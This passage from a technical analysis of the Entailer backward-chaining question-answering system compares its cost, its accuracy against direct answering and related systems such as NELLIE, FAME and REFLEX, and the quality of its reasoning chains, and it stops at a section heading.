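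Direct answering is a reasonable fallback if the interface states plainly that the system found no chain. Using it only where no chain exists keeps every chain the user sees faithful, a guarantee that would be lost if direct scores competed with chain scores on every question. The interface should not print a discarded chain under a direct answer. If the model answers "no" to every option, the system can still choose the option with the highest direct score, which is the one with the weakest "no". Kassner and colleagues do this for their baseline.

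Abstaining keeps both guarantees, and TeachMe makes it useful. When TeachMe has no chain, it reports that it can't find an answer, lists the facts it considered, marks those it judged false and prompts the user to choose one to use. In one session the question was what kind of material a fossil paw print is found in. TeachMe had rejected both "An example of a fossil is a paw print in sedimentary rock" and "Sedimentary rocks are made of hard stones". The user told it that the first was true, but it still couldn't answer, so the user told it to use the second. It then correctly answered hard stones, giving those two facts as its reasons.

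How a test counts abstentions affects the reported accuracy. NELLIE's evaluation counts a question without a proof as wrong. Kassner and colleagues give a system 1/k of a point when it makes no prediction on a question with k options, the average score from random guessing. A system that abstains on 20% of four-option questions scores 5 percentage points higher under the second rule.

Entailer's premises are meant to be sufficient for the hypothesis, not necessary, so an abstention is not evidence that all the options are false. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a different kind of tree, used to judge whether an AI agent has completed a task, which splits a claim into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, the claim that a repair succeeded might become "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". If either part is false,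 so is the claim. Such splits would let a failed premise count against an option, but few science questions can be split this way.

### The cost of a question

Tafjord and colleagues report that answering a four-option question takes about 360 seconds with chains of up to three levels, compared with 80 seconds with one-step chains on the same 48 GB GPU. Even 80 seconds is too slow for most interactive uses.

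Counting the calls to the model shows which steps take the most time. The table gives the maximum number of calls, assuming four options, two premises per set, and no branch stopping early.

| | One level | Three levels, six sets at the top only | Three levels, six sets everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements expanded | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sets generated | 24 | 48 | 168 |
| Premises scored | 48 | 96 | 336 |
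| Steps scored | 24 | 48 | 168 |
| Total calls | 96 | 192 | 672 |

The 28 expansions come from expanding the hypothesis, its two premises and their four premises for each of the four options. Each further level roughly doubles the number of expansions, so a depth limit of five would mean 124.

The reported times differ by a factor of 4.5. In the paper's accuracy tests, the model wrote six sets only at the top level, which should at most double the number of calls. The difference in time may be larger because the timing run used six sets at every level, since the paper gives a sample size of six for that run without mentioning the top. Alternatively, six samples in one batch may take little longer than one sample, so each of the many small calls further down would take almost as long as a big one at the top.

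A program that followed the pseudocode literally would score each premise when checking its set and again when recursing on it. It would also score each selected step twice. For three levels, this adds 84 unnecessary calls to the 192 in the middle column. Storing the scores avoids these calls. The system should key each stored score by the model's full input, because including a question and answer option with the premise can change its score. If premises are scored alone, the system can reuse the score for "Metals conduct electricity" across options and questions.

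The direct score of the hypothesis is also unnecessary for choosing the answer, since the forced first step overrides it, but it is still worth the four calls for comparison with the chain. The shortcut on line 5 applies only after the model has written and scored a step for the premise. Extending the chain from a premise scored 0.995 can raise the chain score by at most half a percent, so an implementation could save time by skipping such a premise before generating a step for it.

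Much of the rest can run in parallel, because the four options don't depend on one another, and neither do the sets for one statement or the scores within a level. Within a branch, though, the system has to generate premises and then score them before it knows which ones to expand. This makes two rounds per level, or six for three levels. Kassner and colleagues give a time of about 2 seconds for a call to the same model, so with enough hardware a question could take around 12 seconds instead of 360.

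REFLEX does not filter premises, so it can expand one without waiting for its score. Kassner and colleagues estimate that five levels would take 10 seconds if everything that can run in parallel does. They estimate "several minutes" for a simple sequential version, which looks too low, since 600 calls of 2 seconds each would take 20 minutes.

### Stopping at a belief or at a text

An Entailer chain is complete from its first step onwards, because each premise that passes the checks is already an acceptable leaf. The system can therefore stop at any point, whether because time has run out or because the gain is too small, and still have a complete chain.

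A system whose chains must end in a trusted text cannot stop at a premise just because the model judges it true, however confidently. NELLIE first looks for a statement in its collection of facts that implies the premise. If it finds none, it has to split the premise further. In the armor example, "Metals conduct electricity" is in WorldTree, the corpus that NELLIE uses. The other premise, that a suit of armor is made of metal, is common knowledge, which WorldTree does not cover well. Without an additional source for that premise, the chain could fail there even though nobody doubts it.

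This makes the search much larger. Weir and colleagues estimate that Entailer evaluates at most a couple of dozen sets of premises, while NELLIE must evaluate hundreds or thousands. NELLIE generates about 120 sets for each statement it expands, some of them built around a retrieved fact so that half of the step is grounded from the start. It stops searching after 180 seconds per option. NELLIE most often got a question wrong because it found no proof of the right answer.

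A person can look up each leaf of a NELLIE chain in its collection of facts. When a chain ends in the model's beliefs instead, only the model's judgment supports a premise such as "Copper is magnetic". But true leaves do not guarantee a true conclusion. NELLIE concluded that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. Both reasons are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them, and a model had accepted the inference. A model also judges whether a fact in the collection implies the premise above it, so an error can enter at the leaf too.

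The two stopping rules can work together. *PruneRAG* (2026) describes a system that breaks a question into smaller ones. If the model is confident enough in its own answer to a smaller question, the system accepts it. Otherwise it splits that question in two, and when a question can't be split any further, it searches a text for the answer. An Entailer-style system could similarly keep firmly believed premises as leaves, extend the doubtful ones, and look up those the model can't find better reasons for. The display should then mark each leaf as a belief or a quotation, since the reader needs to check them differently.

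## Comparing accuracy with direct answering

Entailer can take minutes to answer a question that direct answering handles with one call to the model per option. The extra computation gives the user reasons for an answer, but does not necessarily make the answer better. Tafjord and colleagues aimed to add chains of reasoning without losing much accuracy, not to show that the chains improve it.

The comparison is fair in most respects. Both methods use the same frozen model, so the direct scores and the chains come from the same training data. The model had no training on OBQA or QuaRTz questions. Both methods answer each question once, so neither gets an easier set.

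The comparison does not control for computation. On a four-option question, direct answering makes four calls to the model, while Entailer's best setting makes up to 192. Direct answering could also use more computation, for example by scoring several paraphrases of each hypothesis and averaging the results, but the paper includes no such baseline.

| | OBQA (500 questions) | QuaRTz (557 questions) |
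|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Entailer, best setting | 75.2% | 75.4% |

Tafjord and colleagues tried four settings, sampling either one or six sets of premises for each hypothesis and allowing chains of up to one or three levels. The best setting used six sets and three levels. Sampling more sets gave a small gain at either depth, while allowing more levels made no significant difference. Reporting the best of four settings gives the chains a slight advantage, because direct answering was tried in only one. Using whichever method was more confident on each question reduced faithfulness and did not significantly improve accuracy.

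Accuracy was not a reason to choose Entailer even in 2022. Tafjord and colleagues cite OBQA scores of 88.4% for GPT-3 and 91.0% for Google's PaLM. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, while Entailer has 11 billion. Both GPT-3 and PaLM saw worked examples with written reasons, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Entailer's. Without any examples, GPT-3 scored 57.6%.

### What equal totals hide

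Two methods that each get 376 of 500 questions right might be right on the same 376, in which case the chains would never change whether an answer is right. That is not what happened on OBQA. Tafjord and colleagues counted 51 questions that direct answering got right and Entailer got wrong. Since the totals are equal, another 51 must have gone the other way, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

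| | Direct right | Direct wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer right | 325 | 51 | 376 |
| Entailer wrong | 51 | 73 | 124 |
| Total | 376 | 124 | 500 |

This assumes that the 51 come from the setting that scored 75.2%, which the paper does not state. If they came from a setting that scored 74.0%, for instance, only 45 questions would have had the opposite result.

At least one of the two methods was right on 427 questions, so a perfect chooser between them would score 85.4%, a gain of about 10 points. Choosing by confidence achieved almost none of this gain. The combined system replaced the answer that had the best chain on 84 questions, while a perfect chooser would have needed to replace it on only 51. Accuracy hardly changed, so these replacements must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

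A likely reason is that the two scores are on different scales, so a chain score of 0.85 may not indicate the same accuracy as a direct score of 0.85. One could use labelled questions to measure how often each method is right at each score, then choose the answer from the method with the higher rate. It is unknown whether this would recover much of the 10 points.

Disagreement between the two methods can help identify unreliable answers, even without a good way to choose between them. The methods disagreed on at least 102 questions, and on up to 175 if they always chose different options when both were wrong. Each method was right on 51 of these, for an accuracy of between 29% and 50%. When they agreed, accuracy was at least 82%. A system that runs both methods could warn the user when they disagree and still return the answer with the best chain.

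### How large a difference could go unnoticed

The 102 questions that only one method got right also determine how precise the comparison is. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that got a given question right. The difference between the number of these questions each method got right would have a standard deviation of √102, or about 10 questions (2 percentage points). A 95% margin of error is about twice that, so a tie on OBQA is compatible with chains being up to 4 points better or worse than direct answering.

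If chains were 4 points worse, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting a 2-point difference four times out of five would take about 4,000 questions, and a 1-point difference about 16,000. These figures assume that exactly one of the two methods is correct on a fifth of the questions, as was the case on OBQA. Recording both answers to each question is worthwhile because the margin of error would widen to about 5.4 points with only each method's total score.

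On QuaRTz, Entailer leads by 1.3 points, or seven questions, which is well within chance if the two methods disagree about as often as they do on the other dataset. Under the same assumption, the chains lead by 0.7 points across both datasets combined, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Tafjord and colleagues are therefore right that they found no significant penalty. Elsewhere they write that chains come "without loss of zero-shot accuracy", which is a stronger claim than 1,057 questions can support.

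### Which questions benefit

Entailer did particularly well on questions like the one about the suit of armor, where the model is confident in the premises but uncertain about the hypothesis they support. Its training data presumably included a lot about armor being metal and metals conducting electricity, but little about armor conducting electricity, a conclusion the model can reach by chaining the first two facts.

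Chaining has much less room to improve accuracy when a question asks for a single fact, such as which planet is the largest in the Solar System. Tafjord and colleagues write that Entailer adapts to such questions, but requiring a reasoning step for every hypothesis can still lead to wrong answers. Suppose the direct scores are 0.99 for Jupiter and 0.30 for Saturn. If the best Jupiter chain scores only 0.70 because the model gives a premise about mass a low score, and a poor Saturn chain happens to score 0.75, Entailer returns Saturn.

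A builder could reduce this risk by running the search only when the two highest direct scores are close. If that applied to 30% of questions, the average time for three-level chains would fall from 360 seconds to about 108. The other 70% would have no chain, so this suits a system where accuracy matters more than explanations. A builder could test whether it helps by grouping labelled questions by the gap between the top two direct scores and comparing the methods within each group. The Entailer paper does not include this breakdown.

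### Results from other groups

Two other research groups have run Entailer as a baseline for their own systems. Weir and colleagues compared it with NELLIE, whose chains must end in facts from a corpus. When no fact implies a statement, NELLIE's model writes two premises for it. It sometimes starts from a retrieved fact or follows a sentence pattern from the corpus, such as "X is a kind of Y". A chain's score is that of its lowest-scoring part.

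In *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared Entailer with FAME, which chains forward. FAME retrieves facts from a corpus and combines them into new conclusions until one supports the hypothesis. To choose each action, it tries out possible actions, scores the partial chains they lead to, and favours actions with good results later on, much as game-playing programs choose moves.

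The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly. The OBQA figure for the 11-billion-parameter Entailer comes from its own paper.

| System | Parameters | EntailmentBank | WorldTree | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer, default settings | 0.77 billion | 53.1 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| Entailer, one level | 3 billion | 64.9 | 47.7 | |
| Entailer, up to three levels | 3 billion | 48.7 | 45.2 | |
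| Entailer, one level | 11 billion | 71.1 | 74.1 | |
| Entailer, up to three levels | 11 billion | 73.2 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| NELLIE | 0.77 billion | 43.7 | 38.3 | |
| NELLIE | 3 billion | 71.4 | 71.4 | |
| FAME | 0.77 billion | 67.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Entailer's accuracy rises by about 20 points on EntailmentBank and 30 on OBQA from its smallest model to its largest. FAME beats the smallest Entailer by 14 points on EntailmentBank but scores lower than the largest. On OBQA, which is less similar to the EntailmentBank data that Hong and colleagues used to train FAME, its lead over the smallest Entailer is only one point.

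Some of FAME's advantage comes from its search. Hong and colleagues compared several search strategies on 187 development questions, giving each a budget of 30 actions. Looking ahead scored 67.7%, and Entailer's strategy of generating several candidates and keeping the best scored 62.0%. The gap is about 11 questions, so its size is uncertain, but it fits the earlier point that Entailer commits to a top step too soon.

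The 3-billion-parameter Entailer's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 48.7% when it could build deeper chains. Extending a chain can only raise a hypothesis's score, so a plausible explanation is that the small model accepted bad premises, which raised the scores of wrong answers.

Other numbers in the table give reason to doubt this result. The same change lowered the score by only 2.5 points on WorldTree, although both sets of questions come from ARC, a large collection of school science questions. The one-level score is also 17 points lower on WorldTree than on EntailmentBank, while no other system that Weir and colleagues ran differs by more than 3.5 points between the two. And the 3-billion-parameter model with deeper chains scores below the 0.77-billion-parameter model that Hong and colleagues ran. Weir and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version themselves, with advice from Entailer's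 makers, so it may not be typical. Since it is unclear whether deeper chains hurt small models, a builder using one has good reason to test both depths.

NELLIE came within two points (about six questions) of the largest Entailer on EntailmentBank, although its model is much smaller and it takes every leaf from a corpus or the question itself. These questions favour NELLIE because they were built around facts in WorldTree. OBQA also requires everyday facts, such as what armor is made of, and adding those facts to NELLIE's corpus raised its accuracy on OBQA by 11 to 12 points. How much accuracy a system loses by requiring trusted leaves therefore depends mostly on how well its corpus covers the questions.

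### A possible penalty on EntailmentBank

Neither group tested direct answering with the same model, so their results compare different ways of building chains. While testing REFLEX, Kassner and colleagues found that the largest Entailer model scored 79.4% on EntailmentBank by direct answering, 6.2 points more than Weir and colleagues obtained from it with three-level chains.

The two papers probably used the same questions. Kassner and colleagues used 339, and every overall EntailmentBank percentage that Weir and colleagues report matches a whole number of correct answers out of 339. If so, the scores are 269 correct answers against 248. If exactly one method was right on a fifth of the questions, as on OBQA, this gap of 21 would be about two and a half standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

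The gap in results could still be due to differences between the two programs, since Weir and colleagues wrote their own version of Entailer's search. The two groups may also have worded the hypotheses differently, or only one may have shown the model the original question, which can change its verdicts. A question may have counted as wrong if the search found no chain for any option, whereas direct answering always returns an answer. Scores varied even within the group that built Entailer. On OBQA, direct answering with this model scored 75.2% in the Entailer paper and 74.0% in the REFLEX paper.

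EntailmentBank also differs from the other two datasets because the model was trained on its training questions. This may have improved the direct scores more than the chain scores. If so, the penalty on EntailmentBank would be real but would not appear on OBQA or QuaRTz, which matches the results.

Running backward chaining and direct answering in one program on all 339 questions would settle the comparison. At 360 seconds per question, this would take about 34 hours on a single GPU.

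REFLEX itself barely changed the accuracy of direct answering:

| | EntailmentBank (339) | OBQA (500) | QuaRTz (784) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 79.4% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| REFLEX | 79.9% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The net gain is about five questions out of 1,623. On the same questions, when the system accepted a set of premises, it also accepted their conclusion about 96% of the time, up from between 86% and 88%. Making the model's verdicts more consistent did not make its answers noticeably more accurate, because false verdicts can cause a correct one to be reversed. In one case, the model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas could always provide freshwater. REFLEX reversed this verdict because the model strongly believed that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide freshwater.

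The QuaRTz column also shows why scores from different sets of questions are a poor basis for comparison. The same model scored 74.1% by direct answering on the 557 QuaRTz questions in the Entailer paper, 6 points lower than on the 784 questions used here. That difference is as large as the possible penalty on EntailmentBank.

### The premise check's own contribution

No published Entailer result gives accuracy with the premise check switched off. Tafjord and colleagues saw no point in comparing their chains with unchecked ones because they considered unchecked explanations necessarily worse. Even if the check improves explanations, it could leave accuracy unchanged or lower it by also rejecting true premises for the right option.

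The nearest evidence comes from experiments on checking reasoning steps. On the 187 development questions, FAME's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 61.0% when Hong and colleagues removed the check on whether each step was valid. It fell to 52.9% when they kept that check but removed the one on whether the final conclusion supported the hypothesis. Weir and colleagues report a similar gain for TREEWISE, a successor to NELLIE, which scored 72.8% without better step checkers and 79.2% with them. Both systems take their premises from a corpus, so these results provide little evidence about a model judging the truth of its own premises.

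For one-step chains, a builder can measure the effect of the premise check without calling the model again, provided the program stores the scores of every set it generates, including those it discards. The program can then choose answers using the full product, the step scores alone, or the premises' direct scores alone, and compare the accuracy of the three methods. A separate run without the 0.5 rule shows what discarding sets adds to scoring them. With deeper chains, changing the scoring also changes which premises the system expands, so the search has to run again.

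### Decomposition with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Entailer's full procedure with a model from 2025 or 2026. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test, in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, by splitting questions into smaller ones. For example, they split the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital into questions about which countries were founders, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north.

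Madhwal and colleagues gave nine models 1,433 questions from six datasets, without any documents. Each model first answered the questions directly. It then answered the smaller questions that each one had been split into, first all in one response and then one at a time without seeing the original question. People had checked how each question was split, so a bad split could not explain a wrong answer. The table gives averages over the six datasets for five of the models, with changes in percentage points.

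| Model | Direct accuracy | Change, one response | Change, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Splitting the questions helped the weaker models considerably, but it either did not help the strongest models or made them worse. Asking the smaller questions one at a time, which is closer to Entailer's separate scoring of premises, lowered the scores of the three strongest models by 3 to 4 points each.

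The gains for the smaller models may be somewhat inflated, because when those models answered in one response, they also saw worked examples and a plan that people had checked, while the direct prompt contained only instructions. "Direct" also means something different for GPT-5.1 than for Entailer. GPT-5.1 reasons before it answers, so its direct answer may already include the intermediate steps. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that strong models have learned to take such steps unprompted, so spelling them out adds little.

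Their study also leaves out the stage that defines Entailer. The models did not check whether their intermediate answers were true, nor did they compare support for competing options. A good filter could in principle turn the small losses into gains. Still, the results give no reason to expect breaking up a question to make a strong model more accurate.

Disagreement between the methods still helped identify errors. When the three strongest models gave one answer directly and a different one by backward chaining in a single response, both answers were wrong in 67% of cases. Choosing between the answers could not help in those cases, so Madhwal and colleagues have the system reply "I don't know" whenever they conflict. On one dataset, this caught 90% of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong direct answers, compared with 37% when they asked the model whether it was sure. This approach used five to six times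 as many tokens as direct answering. It can't catch an error when the model gives the same wrong answer with both methods, as GPT-5.1 often did on one of the harder datasets.

### Science questions are now too easy

Current models leave little room for improvement on the kind of question Entailer answered. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes results on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 92.2% with a plain prompt and 91.2% with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. A smaller Gemma model, E4B, scored 90.6% and 88.4%. The largest Entailer scored 64.2% on the 106 EntailmentBank questions that come from ARC-Challenge.

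Backward chaining could add at most 8 points to a direct score of 92%, and a realistic gain would be far too small to detect with 500 questions. A useful new comparison therefore needs questions that the chosen model often gets wrong by direct answering but whose supporting facts it mostly judges correctly, because backward chaining takes its premises from those judgments.

In the same evaluation, Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, scores 27.4% with the plain prompt. This is about what guessing among four options would achieve, which is implausible for a model built for reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Checking for this fault is the first step in comparing two methods, because the program has more chances to misread an answer when a method produces more text.

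### Checkers that reject true statements

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, August 2026) suggests that the checking stage could become the weak point. The study tested systems that look for false assumptions in questions. Given "Why is copper magnetic?", a good system would correct the assumption that copper is magnetic instead of explaining it. A common design lists the assumptions behind a question, asks a model whether each is true, and uses the verdicts to write the response.

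The methods that caught more false assumptions generally also "corrected" more true ones. Wang and colleagues traced this to the checker. Without outside text, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions in a set of questions about cancer, but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With reasoning turned on, it accepted only 22% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it accepted 74% of the true assumptions, and web search raised this only to 76%. Several smaller open-weight models without outside text accepted fewer than a quarter of the true assumptions in both sets.

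Most real questions have no false assumption. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13 of them. When they weighted their results to match that share, direct answering scored higher than every method that checked assumptions.

For questions without a false assumption, a response got full marks if it did not try to correct the user, even if its answer was wrong. This scoring favors direct answering, which rarely corrects anyone, so the result does not mean that direct answering gave more correct answers. The checker's acceptance rates are better evidence for someone building a system, because they come from the same kind of true-or-false query that Entailer uses for premises.

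A strict checker harms Entailer less because wrongly rejecting a premise removes only one set of premises for one option, whereas wrongly rejecting an assumption can spoil the response to a whole question. If a checker accepts 74% of true premises, a set of two true premises passes 55% of the time, and at least one of six such sets passes 99% of the time. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic.

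Sampling six sets of premises can't make up for the checker's low acceptance rate on the cancer questions. If the checker accepts only 33% of true premises, a set of two true premises passes 11% of the time, and all six sets fail about half the time. The right option would then often have no chain, and a wrong option could win with a chain that passed by luck. Builders therefore need to test the checker on true premises as well as false ones, in the subject the system will cover, because a checker that rejects nearly everything would score well on a test made up mostly of false premises.

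Wang and colleagues conclude that checkers often reject statements only because they can't verify them. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a search system whose checker can return "not found" as well as "supported" or "contradicted". It splits a question into requirements and compares each candidate answer with retrieved text. Human reviewers agreed with 142 of 148 verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash and 114 of 118 from GPT-5-mini. The task differs too much from the cancer questions to show that the extra verdict produced this accuracy, but an Entailer-style system could easily adopt the idea. It could look for further support for a "not found" premise, and discard a set of premises only when the model judges one of them false.

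## Judging the quality of the chains

Accuracy figures count how often a system picks the right option, whatever reasons it gives. A chain can support the right option and still be a poor argument for it. Tafjord and colleagues print this one in a sample of Entailer's explanations for correct answers:

- Plants are the source of tomatoes.
  - Plants are the source of food.
  - Tomatoes are a kind of food.

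Both premises are true and on topic. But the other options were turkeys, cows and chickens, and chickens are also a kind of food. If "chickens" replaces "tomatoes", the same argument leads to the conclusion that plants are the source of chickens. The chain therefore gives no reason to prefer tomatoes. The model may choose them only because it already judges the conclusion true and gives the step a higher score.

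Multiple-choice questions make such successes easy, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. In an example from *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a model writes down the wrong structure for a molecule but still picks the right option. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ARC science questions and, using its own score, rated the reasoning behind 51% of their correct answers as flawed. Still, good reasoning and right answers tend to go together. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models found about one defect per solution when another model solved a competition maths problem correctly, and nearly five when it got the answer wrong.

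### A checklist

Informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, has a well-known test for a good argument, which Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed in 1977. Its premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to make the conclusion reasonable to believe. Two more questions help in judging model-written chains, because models often repeat themselves.

| Question | How to check | A case that fails |
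|---|---|---|
| Is each premise true? | Look it up outside the model | "A penny is made of copper", for "A penny could be used as an electrical conductor" |
| Is it relevant? | Ask whether the conclusion would be less believable if the premise were false | "Aluminum is a kind of material", for "A soda can is recyclable" |
| Is it redundant? | Remove it, keep the others, and see if the conclusion follows just as well | An explanation of why squirrels store acorns that states twice that animals need food for nutrients |
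| Do the premises suffice? | Assume they are all true and look for a way the conclusion could be false | The tomato chain |
| Do they say more than the conclusion? | Ask whether someone who doubted the conclusion would accept them | "An animal can catch prey by cracking open a shell", for "An animal can hunt by cracking open a shell" |

The penny chain has the right answer despite its false premise, because the zinc in a modern US penny also conducts electricity.

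The flying dogs example shows why it is best to judge truth and sufficiency separately. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) split these judgments into two tasks in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, because thinking about one interferes with the other. Different people could do each task.

In a chain with several levels, the leaves need checking for truth and every step needs checking for the other four points, because a single bad step removes the support for everything above it.

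### What people thought of Entailer's chains

Tafjord and colleagues asked six annotators to compare Entailer's explanations with those of Macaw, the older question-answering system. The annotators saw 100 pairs of explanations, each pair for the correct answer to an OBQA question. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to four questions much like those in the checklist, then chose the explanation they preferred. The order within each pair was random, and the annotators did not know that two systems were involved.

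Raters judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's explanations, compared with 34% of Macaw's. Across 100 pairs, they preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% and Macaw's in 23%, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper also reports that the annotators judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct. They marked only one as incorrect and were unsure about nearly all the rest, which were mostly vague. They were asked whether *all* the premises were correct, so the 90% may be a share of explanations rather than of individual premises.

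These results are good, but all the explanations were for correct answers. A user doesn't know whether the answer is correct and may be reading the chain to find out, and a clear inference is little help with that. The crowdworkers who labelled Entailer's training data saw only chains for wrong answers, and according to Weir and colleagues, they still accepted most of the steps. Chains for wrong answers can therefore look just as logical, even though a premise is false.

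The explanations also had only one step each, although 338 of Entailer's 500 OBQA chains had two or three levels. If 70% of steps are clear and faults occur independently, both steps of a two-step chain will be clear only about half the time. The paper's abstract gives the 70% figure for "generated chains" without mentioning these restrictions.

The annotators all came from the authors' institute. They varied in age and experience, and they were not told the source of each explanation, which protects against favouritism. But people at an AI research institute may follow terse science arguments more easily than most users. The paper does not report how often the annotators agreed with one another.

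Finally, Entailer also learned from examples of complete arguments, which could account for much of its lead over Macaw. The lead therefore does not show that checking premises improves explanations. A comparison with Entailer's own unchecked output would have separated the two effects.

### Whole chains, and words that change meaning

NELLIE, the system whose chains end in a trusted text, provides some evidence about longer chains. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 of its chains for correct answers and found 39 (78%) perfectly acceptable. Most of the other 11 had one step with something missing. The sample is small, so the true share plausibly lies between roughly 65% and 87%, and the system's makers did the judging. About one in five of the correct answers inspected had a faulty chain, even though the leaves came from a trusted source.

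The same paper describes a fault that one-step evaluations can easily miss. NELLIE supported the claim that cutting wood with a saw requires light by combining "a saw is used for cutting wood" with "saw requires light". It then supported the second premise with "seeing requires light", which treats "saw" as the past tense of "see" instead of the tool.

In another chain, the conclusion that temperature decreases when heat is applied came from the fact that an object cools as heat is transferred *from* it. The paper calls this semantic drift. To check for it, a reader can follow each important word from the top line down to the leaves and make sure it refers to the same thing throughout.

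### Fifty-one wrong answers

Tafjord and colleagues also examined the 51 OBQA questions that Entailer got wrong and direct answering got right. The table gives their classification, with an example of each kind.

| Fault | Share | Conclusion | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Plants in a desert grow closer together | A desert contains little water; as water decreases, plants are forced to grow closer together to conserve it |
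| Faulty question | 20% | Depends on whether "animal" includes humans | Can be sound |
| Near-repetition | 20% | An animal can hunt by cracking open a shell | An animal can catch prey by cracking open a shell; an animal that catches prey hunts it |
| Invalid step | 10% | New leaves begin to grow during fall | Old leaves begin to fall during fall; new leaves begin to grow |
| Reversed inference | 9% | Cooking food requires building a fire | Cooking food requires heating it; fire can heat things |
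| Ignored exception | 8% | Seeds are often inside a strawberry | Seeds are often inside fruits; a strawberry is a kind of fruit |

The paper describes near-repetition only as a pattern, so that example comes from its sample of explanations for correct answers.

**False beliefs** are the hardest errors to spot by reading. The desert argument is valid, and a reader who doesn't know that desert plants tend to grow far apart won't notice anything wrong. The direct score should have removed the false premise, but the model scored it as true, so only an outside source would help.

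**Faulty questions** were ambiguously worded or had more than one defensible option. The chain is reasonable, but its answer differs from the answer key. Checking the premises or steps cannot fix this, so a builder should set these questions aside before deciding what to improve.

**Near-repetitions** pass both of Entailer's checks, but it is less obvious how they can produce a wrong answer to a question that direct answering got right. The model may have scored the reworded sentence higher than the original, which asking about several paraphrases would reveal. Otherwise, the right option's chain must have scored lower than that option's direct score, allowing the repetitive chain to win.

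The step score should have caught the invalid steps and reversed inferences. A reader can catch them by imagining a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. An electric stove refutes the argument about fire. In the leaves example, no premise places the new growth in the fall.

**Ignored exceptions** are less clearly the checker's fault. Most people would accept the strawberry argument if they had never seen a strawberry, and that is roughly the standard used to train Entailer. Its form for crowdworkers had a box for facts that are generally correct but "don't hold for this particular situation", but the model's two scoring tasks have no such option. The hypothesis's direct score is useful here because it may reflect information about strawberries that the chain leaves out. A high chain score with a low direct score is a good reason to look for an exception.

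Faulty questions and near-repetitions together make up 40% of these errors, and stricter versions of Entailer's two checks would not address them. The proportions may differ for the other questions Entailer got wrong, which direct answering also got wrong. False beliefs and faulty answer keys are probably more common there, since both would affect the two methods alike.

### A stricter standard for a step

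Judging the chains is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as a good step. Weir and colleagues tried to reduce this disagreement with a detailed rubric based on informal logic. They used it to build a dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), with 267 steps for ARC science questions and 775 for HotpotQA questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the steps. Some supported right answers, others supported premises further down a chain, and the rest supported the wrong answer that GPT-4 rated closest to correct.

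Annotators scored each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance and redundancy, and for science questions also for truth. They then gave the whole step a score for sufficiency, following a list of more than 30 conditions. These are some of the conditions for science questions:

- The score is at most 4 if the premises omit something a ten-year-old would fill in from common sense.
- It is at most 3 if they omit something a ten-year-old would not fill in.
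- It is exactly 3 if one premise is false but the step would otherwise be perfect.
- It is at most 2 if there is any logical error, or if a premise restates the conclusion.
- It is 1 if the premises contradict the conclusion.

A step passes if it scores 4 or 5. The desert argument would score 3 and fail. The hunting argument might pass, because the rubric lets a premise restate the conclusion if another premise explains the change of wording. Here, that other premise is "an animal that catches prey hunts it". A builder who wants chains to provide independent evidence would need to remove this exception.

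One HotpotQA step shows that premises can be relevant without establishing the conclusion. The conclusion is that the actor Frank Vincent appeared in several mob movies by Ralph De Vito. The premises include that Vincent appeared in several mob movies and that De Vito directed several. The annotators rated both as relevant and not redundant, but no premise establishes that these were the same movies, so the step got a 3.

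Only 27% of the steps met this standard. No step for a wrong science answer met it, which is the right result. Some steps for wrong HotpotQA answers did, because the annotators did not check whether those premises were true.

The 27% is compatible with the 70% from Entailer's evaluation. Entailer had already filtered the explanations in that evaluation, all of them were for correct answers, and the annotators had no long list of faults to look for. Whether most chains are good therefore depends heavily on the standard and the sample.

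The labels were more consistent than Entailer's training labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 against 0.34, but some of this gain probably came from the annotators rather than the rubric. Four of the paper's authors did the labelling after working through examples together, while Entailer used crowdworkers with short instructions. Annotators still disagree often at an alpha of 0.53. Jacovi and colleagues, who trained their annotators over three pilot rounds and collected five labels for each item, reached 0.46 on logical steps. A builder should have at least two people label each step and discuss the cases where they differ.

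### Why accepting a bad step costs more

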